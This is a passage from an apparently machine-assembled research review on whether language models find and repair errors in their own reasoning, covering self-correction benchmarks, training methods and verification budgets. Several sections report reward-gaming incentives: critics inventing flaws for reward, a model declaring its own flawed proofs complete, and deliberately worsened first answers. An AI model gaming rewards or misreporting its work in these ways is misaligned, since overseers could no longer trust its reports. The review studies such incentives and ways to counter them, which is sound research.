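People often spot a mistake in a colleague's work that they would miss in their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests for a similar pattern in models by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model continues from a reply that already contains the 3, as if the model had written it.

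blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake seems to be its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers in 80% of cases when the mistake seems to be the user's, and in 20% when it seems to be its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The errors tested ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to real mistakes in competition math. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that had no training in long reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had a blind spot of 52.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had one of 41.4%.

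The models could correct the same error when it appeared in the user's message, so they did not lack the knowledge. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. With its thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors in its own replies, and from 79.3% when "Wait" was added after them. With thinking mode on, it recovered from 89.4%. Models that reason at length had almost no blind spot, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own replies than on those in the user's message. Tsui traces the difference to training data. Typical collections of model answers contain almost no words such as "Wait" or "However", while those written by reasoning models contain dozens per answer.

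The 64.5% figure is for planted errors, most of which the models would not have made. Tsui also took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's work. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least that share when they first made them. They may be unable to recognize the rest in any context.

Tsui's experiment changes both who states the error and where it appears. An error in the user's message comes just before a new reply, where the model can naturally object, but to correct an error in its own reply, the model has to interrupt itself. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, kept the position fixed. Seven models each continued solutions that had an error planted in the opening. The model itself had written some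 of the openings and another model had written the others, but every opening appeared in the model's own reply.

On grade-school problems, it made little difference which model had written the opening. Llama 3.3 70B reached the correct answer 43% of the time from its own openings and 46% from the other model's. The corresponding figures were 42% and 39% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and 89% and 87% for DeepSeek's R1. The exception was QwQ, an early reasoning model, with 66% and 24%. It seems to have stopped its usual self-checking when it had to continue in another model's style.

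These results suggest that models without reasoning training treat an error differently when it appears in their own reply, but that having written the surrounding text matters much less. Reasoning models had almost no blind spot. Having written the surrounding text made little difference to R1 but a large difference to QwQ.

### Recovering without noticing

Silver and colleagues present their results as evidence that models can correct themselves without being asked. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B continued from a planted overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, wrote that the problem gives 1.2, and recalculated. But the three smallest models, which normally solved 88% to 91% of the grade-school problems, solved only 9% to 12% when they continued from their own opening steps with an error planted in them. Even the two 70-billion-parameter models lost more than half of their accuracy. Only R1 recovered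 almost fully. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors may have been easier to catch than natural ones. The overtime error, for instance, contradicts a number in the question.

A correct final answer does not show that the model noticed a mistake in its reasoning. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates three reactions to a falsified step: the model can continue as if the step had never been altered, point out the error and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. On grade-school problems, Gemma 2 9B silently continued in 94.5% of cases and openly corrected the error in 1.6%. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the error in 41% of cases and openly corrected it in 22%, though two human readers thought the model that classified the reactions had counted too many open corrections.

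These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Silver and colleagues. Gemma 2 9B followed only 3.9% of the errors on grade-school problems, while the larger Gemma 2 27B lost most of its accuracy on the same kind of problem. The types of error used probably explain the difference. Silver and colleagues had a strong model alter the opening of a solution, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", which changes everything that follows. In the Gemma 2 9B experiment, a program changed one number or operator, often late in the solution, and the remaining steps may not have depended on it.

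### Confidence while writing

Some agent programs ask a model to rate its confidence after every step, and go back when the rating drops. This works only if the rating drops at mistakes. Theron tested whether it does, using four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters. After each step, the models rated their confidence in that step and in the whole solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then marked the first error in each of 2,017 flawed solutions.

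At the first error, the models' average confidence in the solution so far was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other three models' errors. Theron also measured how well low confidence identified steps at or after the first error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Among steps at the same position in a solution, the models scored between 0.50 and 0.56. A method that ignored confidence and rated later steps as more suspect scored about 0.7, because later steps are more likely to come after a mistake.

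The models also mostly gave the same confidence for the whole solution as for its latest step. Their confidence in the whole should usually have fallen as the solution got longer, because small doubts about each step add up.

Yet the models did react to doubt when someone else supplied it. Theron replaced the confidence figures at the wrong step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. The results below are from the version with an added instruction to re-examine earlier steps if confidence was below 50%.

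| Model | Flawed work corrected, 95% | Flawed work corrected, 10% | Sound work still correct, 95% | Sound work still correct, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 89.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.6% | 32.5% | 76.2% | 53.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.9% | 9.4% | 69.3% | 58.3% |
| Phi-4, 14.7B | 3.5% | 38.5% | 90.3% | 81.2% |

Doubt helped after a mistake and did harm after a sound step. It therefore pays only if enough of the alarms are real:

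minimum share of real alarms = harm to sound work / (gain on flawed work + harm to sound work)

For Llama, a false alarm does 22.8 points of harm and a real one brings a gain of 15.9, so at least 59% of alarms must be real for the monitor to help overall. For Qwen, 28% is enough. The Phi-4 figures are rough because they come from only 25 problems. False alarms also accumulate. A monitor that wrongly objects to 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of interrupting the model at least once in five such steps.

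Even when a particular step was explicitly marked in the text as containing an error, the models reached the correct answer only 13% to 43% of the time, about the same range as PaLM 2 three years earlier. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, found that models they had trained on planted errors sometimes caught their own mistakes and then repeated them.

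The models may have detected the error even though their stated confidence stayed flat, just as the models that Saunders and colleagues studied may have had information that they left out of their critiques. Theron did not compare the stated confidence with the probabilities the models gave to their own tokens, or ask the models to review the same steps afterward in a new conversation. Either test could show whether the models fail to detect the error or only fail to report it.

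### Stronger models

Most of the discouraging results come from old or small models. Huang and colleagues and Tyen and colleagues used models from 2023, and none of Theron's models had training in long reasoning. The largest model in the Thought-ICS experiments has 120 billion parameters. Reasoning training evidently changes a lot, given the results for R1 and the near-absence of a blind spot in reasoning models.

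Models have also become better at locating mistakes. Von Recum and colleagues gave newer models the PaLM 2 chains that Tyen and colleagues had marked. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, identified the right step 84% of the time on average, with results ranging from 64% to 92% depending on the task. The comparison figure for GPT-4 was 40% when it read each chain as a whole, but it had reached 53% when it judged one step at a time. Word sorting remained the hardest task for o3.

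Those mistakes were simple and made by another model. These studies use the frontier models of late 2026 only to judge other models' work, which Claude Opus 5.5 did well when it had the reference solution. Their own mistakes are probably harder for them to find. A reasoning model has usually checked its work several times before it answers, so those checks have already missed any error left in the final answer.

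## Can training teach a model to find and repair its decisive error?

Training can make a model better at locating errors, and the clearest evidence comes from separate verifiers trained to do this. Most studies train a model to solve problems and report only how many it solves, so we can't tell whether an improved model has become better at finding its mistakes or just makes fewer of them.

### Which step gets the blame?

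In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and every attempt receives

credit = reward − average reward of all attempts at the same problem

where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model tries the jacket problem eight times and gets $150 twice. The average is 0.25, so every token in the two correct attempts gets a credit of 0.75, and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.25. Training then discourages the correct calculation that 20% of $120 is $24 just as much as the false rule in step 1. Deciding which steps deserve the blame is called the credit assignment problem. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. GRPO, the method that most of these studies use as their baseline, also divides the credit by the spread of the rewards, but it has the same two weaknesses.

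A program can identify the faulty step in a formal proof, but there is no such checker for reasoning in ordinary prose. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards individual proof commands as well as whole proofs, and treats every command after the first error as invalid. Dropping that rule lowered performance significantly.

### Comparing a failed attempt with a solution

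In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a model identify which of its own steps was at fault. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, and hard competition problems with reference solutions.

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
2. It compares its attempt with the reference solution, step by step.
3. It names the first critical error, meaning a false statement or fallacy that derails the reasoning and that no later step corrects.
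4. It writes a replacement for that step without giving away the answer.
5. The model continues from the replacement 32 times. The researchers keep the example if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer.
6. They train the model to write its original steps up to the error, followed by the replacement, and then apply ordinary reinforcement learning.

Errors that the model later corrects don't count as critical, so a critical error is close to a decisive one. Comparing an attempt with a correct solution is also much easier than solving the problem. A model given the solution to the jacket problem only has to detect that the solution treats $120 as 80% of the old price and its own attempt does not.

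Before training on the replacements, Yang and colleagues tested them on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times each.

| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once in 32 tries | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 40 | 0.10% |
| The steps before the error | 31 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and the error | 29 | 0.07% |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
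| Those steps and a replacement written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

The replacements raised the success rate 22-fold, but cutting out the error made almost no difference. As with SearchAuditor's restarted web searches, knowing only the error's location helped little. Much of the replacements' benefit must have come from the reference solutions, since the success rate was only about a ninth as high without them.

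Because the second and third rows are nearly tied, this test also can't confirm that the model named the right step. On problems this hard, it may simply make the same mistake again. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) ran a similar test on 800 failed answers to easier problems, using a separate judge to name the error. A model tried each problem four times from just before the named step and four times from just after it, and it succeeded less often when the step was included. This is an easy way to check a location without human labels. It would be more convincing alongside the same test on randomly chosen steps, because keeping more of a failed answer tends to lower the chance of success anyway.

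Yang and colleagues kept 1,076 problems for training and left out the successful continuations. On a sample of 235 problems, the model solved 202 after training on the text up to and including the replacement, but only 111 after training on the whole corrected solution. The researchers suggest that copying whole solutions leaves the model less room to explore during reinforcement learning.

On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Most of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which reached 23.5% without any replacements. The test used 40 problems, so the remaining difference is less than one problem. The paper's reported averages, 33.7 compared with 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, include scores on the training problems. Across only the four test sets, they are 34.9 and 32.0.

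After training, the model assigned higher probability to the replacement steps, even on unseen problems. This suggests that InT mainly teaches a model to avoid certain mistakes, which is useful but a different skill from finding them. The study did not test whether the trained model was any better at finding errors.

### Restarting from the model's own guess

Competition problems usually have reference solutions, but most other work doesn't. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SRPO, a method that uses Thought-ICS for training and needs only a way to tell whether the final answer is right. The model cuts a failed attempt just before the thought it considers wrong, then continues from that point four times. The four attempts share the same opening, so any difference in their results must come from what follows. Training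 therefore updates the model only on the steps after the cut and assigns no blame to the earlier ones.

Samanta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B on 400 olympiad problems. Qwen did not improve on other olympiad problems from the same collection, scoring 26.0% before training and 25.5% after, but its accuracy rose from 26.6% to 45.5% on physics questions and from 65.8% to 80.6% on commonsense questions. The researchers count these gains as generalization. However, since Qwen did not improve on the kind of problem it trained on, it may have learned something simpler than repairing errors, such as how to present an answer.

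Choosing the right thought also explains only part of the improvement, since going back to a random thought gave 39.8% in physics and 77.7% on the commonsense questions. The physics results varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 12 to 13 points.

Samanta and colleagues checked where the trained OLMo model chose to restart on programming problems, using Claude Opus 4.5 to mark the first failure. About half of the restarts were at or before the marked step. At least one of the four new attempts succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the model restarted after the marked step. Locating the error well evidently helps, although an earlier restart also gives the model more room to change course. The check has no figure for the untrained model, so it can't show whether training improved location. The researchers consider location the method's bottleneck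 and suggest training a separate model for it.

### Comments from a second model

In *STRIDE*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a separate verifier alongside the model that writes the solutions. The verifier comments on each step and then judges whether the whole solution is right. Its reward depends only on that final verdict, so nobody has to label steps.

When a solution fails and the verifier rejects it, the writer reads the verifier's comments and tries again from the first step they criticize. It also restarts from every earlier step, in case the error began before the verifier noticed it. If the verifier objected only to step 4 of the jacket solution, one restart would still begin at step 1. Training depends only on whether the final answers are correct, so the writer learns nothing from a misleading comment that makes every new attempt fail.

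The verifier became much better at locating errors. GPT-5 judged that it had located the error correctly 8% of the time at the start of training and 68% at the end. This is direct evidence that rewarding a model only for its verdicts can also teach it to locate errors, presumably because checking the steps is the best way to reach a correct verdict. However, the judge was another model, and the starting rate of 8% is low enough that some of the gain may come from learning to follow the required format.

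The writer improved as well. With Qwen models, it averaged 51.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.1% for TANGO, an earlier method that turns a verifier's comments into numerical rewards, and 37.0% for GRPO. On tests of logic, code, commonsense and table reading, STRIDE averaged 64.9%, TANGO 61.1% and GRPO 57.6%. With Llama-3.1-8B, STRIDE beat GRPO by 3.7 points in mathematics and 1.9 on the other tests.

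To see what the gains depended on, Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the method and measured the Qwen writer's accuracy on MATH-500.

| Restarts from | Comments shown | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No restarts (GRPO) | No | 74.6% |
| The named step only | No | 74.8% |
| The named step only | Yes | 78.5% |
| The named step and all earlier ones | No | 79.1% |
| The named step and all earlier ones | Yes | 84.6% |

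As with InT, going back to the named step without an explanation gave almost no gain. Restarting from all the earlier steps helped even without an explanation, so that part of the gain didn't require locating the exact step. The quality of the verifier still mattered, as the full method reached only 75.2% with an untrained one.

### Training on selected passages

*STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) concentrates training on the passages that seem to decide the result. An annotator, which can be another model or the model in training, marks up to a quarter of the text, choosing either the key passages in correct solutions or the root errors in wrong ones. A copy of the model acts as teacher and receives a note that the model in training doesn't see. The note describes the type of passage, for example that a solution missed a case. At the marked passages, training moves the model's next-token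 predictions toward the teacher's. This guidance fades out by step 40 of 300, and training continues with GRPO alone.

On Qwen3-8B, the best version of the method used key passages from correct solutions, so it did not involve locating errors. It averaged 81.5% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and a graduate-level science test, compared with 78.8% for GRPO (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.4 to 4.9 points) and 79.0% for the model before training. The version that used errors averaged 80.1%. Its gain over GRPO was larger on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where it averaged 60.2% compared with 57.7%.

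The choice of passage did matter. Guiding the smaller model on marked errors gave better results on validation problems than guiding it on random passages covering the same share of the text. Guiding it on every token lowered the final average to 56.7%.

When Qwen3-8B marked its own solutions during training, the gain over GRPO was 1.9 points, but the confidence interval (−0.25 to 3.75) included zero. With a larger Qwen model of 32 billion parameters as annotator, the gain was only 1.1 points. Wang and colleagues compared annotators only by the accuracy of the trained model, so their results don't show which annotator located errors best, or whether the model in training improved at locating them. The benefit outside mathematics was also limited. On the science test, the method kept Qwen3-8B at its original 58.3%, while GRPO lowered it to 53.9%.

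### Rewarding a better second attempt

An older approach rewards a model for improving its answer, without training it to locate the error. SCoRe, from 2024, has a model answer twice and adds a reward for improvement between the two attempts. A model could exploit this by making its first answer worse, so SCoRe also tries to keep first answers as they were before this training. S2R, from 2025, first trains a model on example solutions that include checking and correction, then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen both skills.

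In Samanta and colleagues' comparison, SCoRe raised Qwen's accuracy on commonsense questions from 65.8% to 78.0% but lowered OLMo's accuracy in physics from 45.4% to 29.4%.

*ReCrit* (2026) applies the idea to scientific questions, with a reward for each possible outcome of a review.

| First answer | After review | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1.0 |
| Correct | Correct | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
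| Correct | Wrong | −1.0 |

The reward is 1.1 higher if the model fixes a wrong answer than if it leaves it wrong, and 1.6 lower if it spoils a correct answer than if it keeps it. Changing answers therefore raises the total reward only if the model fixes at least about three for every two it spoils. This addresses the main weakness of untrained self-correction, which often spoiled more answers than it fixed. But the reward is the same whether the model found its mistake or solved the problem again.

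### Why critics invent flaws

Researchers can train a critic on errors whose location they already know. To train CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, people inserted bugs into code and described them as if they had found them in review. CriticGPT caught many real bugs but also reported some that didn't exist.

If a critic earns a reward for every flaw it reports, its best strategy is to report flaws everywhere. Deducting points for false alarms on sound work removes only part of the incentive, as Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain. They began by training a verifier on proofs that experts had graded 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). It lists the flaws it finds, gives a grade, and earns

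reward = 1 − |verifier's grade − expert's grade|

Suppose the jacket solution has a grade of 0. One analysis points out that the discount applies to the old price. Another falsely claims that 20% of $120 is not $24. Both end with a grade of 0, so both earn the full reward. On flawed work, a model can therefore earn the full reward by inventing a flaw, which is easier than finding a real one.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented flaw can reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed as accurate as before. The rise may partly show that the verifier learned to satisfy the meta-verifier.

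They then trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Before this training, the model tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward was

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned grade × quality of the self-analysis

The grade comes from the verifier, and the quality score comes from meta-verification. The table shows the reward for an accurate self-analysis and the highest reward the model can get by claiming that a flawed proof is complete.

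| Grade of the proof | Accurate self-analysis | Claim that the proof is complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 at most |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and repairing the flaw first pays best.

The model's grades distinguished its better proofs from its worse ones. When it wrote 32 proofs for each problem, the one it graded highest scored well above the average. A much larger search, starting from 64 proofs per problem with 64 checks on each, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that when the model failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

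This is the strongest evidence here that a model can learn to find flaws in its own work without a reference solution. It is still indirect evidence about whether the model locates errors correctly, because the study did not compare the reported flaws with errors that people had marked. Training also needed human graders at the start, although automatic labels replaced them in the last two rounds.

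### Training on labeled runs

Agents offer a more direct test, because researchers have labeled the mistakes in many of their runs. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six large models to find the first mistake in long runs of programming and computer use. The best result was 26.8% on the programming runs and 32.3% on the computer-use runs. They then trained Scout, a verifier with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labeled runs. Scout first learned from written explanations of the correct labels, then from reinforcement learning with this reward for failed runs:

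reward = 0.7 × (share of correct steps accepted × share of wrong steps caught) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right

A verifier that accepts every step scores zero on the part in brackets, as it would with F1. Averaging the two shares would instead give it 0.5. In a run with 27 correct steps and 3 wrong ones, a verifier that accepts 24 of the correct steps and catches 2 of the wrong ones scores 0.59 on that part, for a total reward of about 0.71.

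Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models, even in bioinformatics runs, a field absent from its training. That is evidence that the skill transfers to new fields, but the benchmark contains only 38 failed bioinformatics runs. Scout also raised success on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer use, from 81.8% to 90.2% by choosing among several runs according to its confidence that each run as a whole was correct. Because this method judges whole runs, the gain isn't evidence that Scout can locate mistakes. Scout learned to find the first mistake, which need not be decisive, since agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake.

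*MiRL* (2026) targets the decisive error more closely. Its localizer flags an agent's next step only if it is likely to lead to failure. A teacher model then writes a correction, and the run continues from that correction so that later errors can also be found.

*SCOPE* (2026) trained agents to find their own critical errors in two settings outside mathematics and programming: WebShop, a simulated online store, and ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Training on labeled examples made the agents substantially better at locating these errors, and on one overall measure a trained model with 3 billion parameters beat an untrained one with 7 billion. An analyzer modeled on an earlier method, which learns by reviewing whole runs, was markedly worse at identifying the step where the critical error occurred, especially in ALFWorld.

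## Does checking one chosen step beat checking them all?

This depends mainly on how often the chosen step is the right one. Suppose an argument has ten steps, one of which contains an error that overturns the conclusion, and a verifier has ten units of effort. A unit could be a thousand tokens or five minutes of an expert's time.

Uniform verification spends one unit on each step. If a one-unit check finds an error half the time, uniform verification catches this one with probability 0.5. Targeted verification spends all ten units on one step. If that step contains the error, say it finds the error with probability 0.95. If the error is anywhere else, it finds nothing. With q as the chance of choosing the right step,

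targeted verification wins if 0.95 × q > 0.5, which means q > 0.53.

A verifier that chose a step at random would pick the right one 10% of the time and catch fewer than 10% of errors. Spending ten times the effort on a step less than doubles the chance of finding an error there, so checking more thoroughly can't make up for choosing the wrong step.

The threshold is lower when errors are harder to find. If a one-unit check finds only 20% of errors, checking one chosen step is better once q passes 21%. If it finds 90%, q has to pass 95%. The threshold also depends on how much effort it takes to choose the step. If choosing uses half the budget and the remaining five units find the error 85% of the time, the threshold rises from 53% to 59%. Models' results fall on both sides of these thresholds. They named the decisive step in 12% to 47% of failed agent runs, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 85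 of 100 first errors in fairly easy mathematics when given the solution.

### One step, three steps or ten

A verifier can also split its effort among a few steps. Suppose that with a third of its effort, it finds an error in a step 80% of the time. The table shows how often each plan catches the error, depending on how likely each of the verifier's first three choices is to contain it.

| Chance that the error is in the first, second and third choice | Check one step | Check three | Check all ten |
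|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 8%, 4% | 76% | 74% | 50% |
| 40%, 25%, 15% | 38% | 64% | 50% |
| 20%, 15%, 10% | 19% | 36% | 50% |

Checking three steps beats checking one when the second and third choices together are at least a fifth as likely to be right as the first. Checking three beats checking all ten when the three include the error more than 62.5% of the time. A verifier with a fairly good but uncertain idea of which step is wrong should therefore check a few steps.

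The arguments considered so far all contain an error, but many arguments don't, and each check of a sound step may raise a false alarm. If that happens 5% of the time, ten checks wrongly reject a sound argument 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), three checks 14% and one check 5%. The figure for one check assumes that the ten units spent on one step produce a single verdict. If they produce ten separate verdicts, any of which can reject the argument, sound arguments could be rejected as often as with ten checks of different steps.

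False alarms can matter more than naming the right step. Suppose half of all arguments are flawed, and missing an error is as bad as rejecting a sound argument. Uniform verification then fails on 45% of arguments, because it misses half of the errors and rejects 40% of the sound arguments. Checking one step does better once q exceeds 16%. The threshold rises to 32% if rejecting a flawed argument because of a false alarm about one of its sound steps counts as a success.

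### Dependence, doubt, detection and cost

When checks differ in price and reliability, the rule for ranking Anna's steps needs two more terms:

value of a check = P(the step is wrong) × P(the conclusion falls, if it is) × P(the check finds the error, if there is one) / cost of the check

For Anna's train time, the first two factors came to 0.05, and for the interview's starting time 0.01. Suppose that looking up the train takes two minutes and reveals an outdated time in 95% of cases, while rereading the invitation takes ten seconds and always reveals a mistake. Looking up the train is then worth about 0.024 per minute, and rereading the invitation 0.06. Anna should reread the invitation before looking up the train, even though the train is the bigger worry. Checking a step also leaves less to find there, which lowers the value of a second look, so checking three steps can be better than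 checking one.

This rule ranks the checks but does not specify when to stop checking. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) worked out when a weak check is worth following with a strong one. A weak verifier, such as a reward model, gives each step or answer a score between 0 and 1. A strong verifier, such as an expert, takes more resources to use. They assume that the strong verifier is always right and that the weak verifier's scores are calibrated, so that 80% of steps with a score of 0.8 are correct.

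Suppose that a strong check costs 1, accepting a wrong step costs 10, and rejecting a correct one costs 5. For a step with score w, the expected costs are

- 10 × (1 − w) to accept it unchecked
- 5 × w to reject it unchecked
- 1 to pay for the strong check.

Under these assumptions, the best policy is to reject steps that score below 0.2, accept those above 0.9, and check the rest. Kiyani and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy with two thresholds like this. The benefit over checking every step depends on how often the scores are near 0 or 1. A verifier that gave every step the same score, equal to the share of steps that are correct, would be perfectly calibrated but could not be used to choose which steps to check.

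They tested the idea on small Sudoku puzzles, which a model filled in one digit at a time. With only the weak verifier, it solved 33.6% of them. Strong checks on every digit raised this to 44.2%, using 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. When they chose which digits to check, the model solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle and 42.7% with 2.14. The lower number of checks still gave 86% of the benefit of checking every digit, with 40% of the strong checks. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where they checked whole answers, the scores were less decisive and the savings smaller. The model got 60% correct with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8.

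Kiyani and colleagues also send the strong verifier a small random share of the cases where the weak verifier is confident. Otherwise, an overconfident weak verifier could keep accepting errors undetected.

The policy selects steps to check only by how doubtful they are, regardless of how much the conclusion depends on them. That suits Sudoku, where one wrong digit usually ruins the puzzle. In Anna's argument, it would use a strong check on the café.

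### Checking 4% of a coding agent's steps

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from programming. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Checking a step meant generating alternatives to the agent's next action and choosing the best before the agent acted. They first tried several rules for deciding which steps to check, running each rule once. The model MiniMax-M2.7 was the agent and also judged the alternatives.

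| Steps checked | Share of steps | Problems solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| All | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Fixing the bug | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking all the steps and checking only the final ones gave results that differed by three problems out of 500, so the table mostly shows that the extra checks didn't help. Checking every fifth step didn't help either, so any benefit probably depends on which steps are checked as well as how many.

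They then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to score each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low. It asked for alternatives at 3.4% of MiniMax's steps, which raised the share of solved problems from 75.5% to 77.2% and the cost by 9%. When MiniMax judged alternatives at every step, it solved 75.3% at more than three times the cost. With a second agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selective checking raised the share from 72.6% to 74.3% and the cost by 13%, while checking every step solved 72.7% at four times the cost. Both agents improved with selective checking, but the gains are small given the reported spread of around one point. The cost figures exclude the small model, and the team tuned its threshold for MiniMax on 202 of the 500 problems used for these results.

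Those 202 problems also provide the cleanest test, because the verifier stayed the same and only the share of steps it checked changed. MiniMax solved 68.5% of them alone, 72.3% with fewer than 0.5% of its steps checked, and 67.2% with every step checked. Checking every step seems to have done harm, presumably because the verifier sometimes replaced a good action with a worse one. Zou and colleagues suspect this happened because the verifier was trained on varied actions from several models but had to rank similar proposals from one. Checking every step did less harm with another version of the verifier that lacked the special training.

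Selective checking won here with less effort, which is more than the break-even calculation requires. But the team never put the saved effort into the selected steps, so the experiment does not show what spending ten units on one step would achieve. The experiment also concerns choosing an action from alternatives laid out side by side, which a finished argument does not provide.

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026) reports a larger effect for mathematics. A small Llama model proposed several candidates for each step of a MATH problem, and a process reward model checked some of them.

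| Candidates checked | Checks per problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.0 | 45.0% |
| All that pass simple rules, such as no undefined symbols | 58.0 | 47.6% |
| A fixed number of the highest ranked | 54.0 | 51.8% |
| A varying number of the highest ranked | 44.8 | 55.2% |

The last row uses 30% fewer checks than the first (the abstract gives 44%), yet its accuracy is ten points higher. This is odd because removing checks can't by itself catch more errors. The ranking probably also affects which of the accepted candidates the system uses, so part of the gain may come from better choices rather than better-placed checks. The explanation for varying the number of checks is also unclear. Qu writes that a decision should get more checks when the candidates' scores are close together, but the formula appears to give more when they are far apart.

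### Checking a short list of key claims

Another way to save effort is to reduce a solution to the claims that matter and check all of those. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this called AGPV, which divides the work among several agents.

1. One agent turns the solution into an ordered list of key claims. It adds claims that the problem requires but the solution never states, for example that no solutions are missing.
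2. A second agent checks the claims in order, running Python where a calculation would help, and stops at the first failure.
3. A third agent summarizes what failed and why.
4. A fourth agent keeps the sound part of the solution and reworks the rest.
5. The process repeats with a new or updated list, for up to three rounds.

AGPV raised average accuracy from 42.2% to 63.8% across four models on 170 competition problems. The best older method, Self-Refine, in which a model comments on its whole answer and then revises it, reached 50.3%. But with the model DeepSeek Flash, AGPV used about 89,000 tokens per problem and Self-Refine about 36,000. The team therefore also compared the answers each method had reached after the same number of tokens.

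| Token limit per problem | AGPV | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 54.7% | 59.4% |
| 90,000 | 65.9% | 61.8% |
| 700,000 | 74.1% | 62.4% |

AGPV overtakes Self-Refine at about 61,000 tokens. Below that, careful checking uses up the budget before it has led to enough corrections. The lower rows overstate AGPV's advantage, because Self-Refine stopped after three rounds and could not use most of the larger budgets. A fairer test would have let Self-Refine continue, or run it several times and taken a vote.

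The team also removed parts of AGPV one at a time, using a newer version of DeepSeek Flash.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full AGPV | 77.1% | 154,000 |
| Continues past the first error | 74.1% | 227,000 |
| No prompt to look for omissions | 72.4% | 198,000 |
| No list of key claims | 71.8% | 245,000 |
| No mathematical tools | 67.1% | 55,000 |

The tools helped most, adding 17 correct answers on the 170 problems. The list of key claims added nine, and without it the system used 59% more tokens. Together, these results are decent evidence that the list helps, though the difference of nine problems may be partly luck.

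One published case shows why the tools help so much. The task was to count the ways to arrange the numbers 1 to 7 in a circle so that no two neighbors have a product above 20. DeepSeek Pro answered 28 because it wrongly ruled out placing 6 next to 1. The verifier used Python to go through every arrangement and found 56 valid ones. This solved the whole problem by brute force and hardly checked the false step. The correcting agent then worked out what DeepSeek Pro's solution had missed.

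The case also illustrates the third factor in the rule, the chance that a check finds the error. Zou and colleagues prove that AGPV accepts only correct solutions if the list covers everything that matters and every check is reliable. In practice, a quarter of the solutions that passed every check in the first round had the wrong answer. One problem asked for every remainder that an expression can leave when divided by 32. The verifier picked the right claim to check, that the solution had found all the remainders, but calculated only the first 50 cases. It found the same 11 remainders as the solution and accepted it. The 51st case gives a twelfth, and the full answer has 16.

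### Summarize, then check

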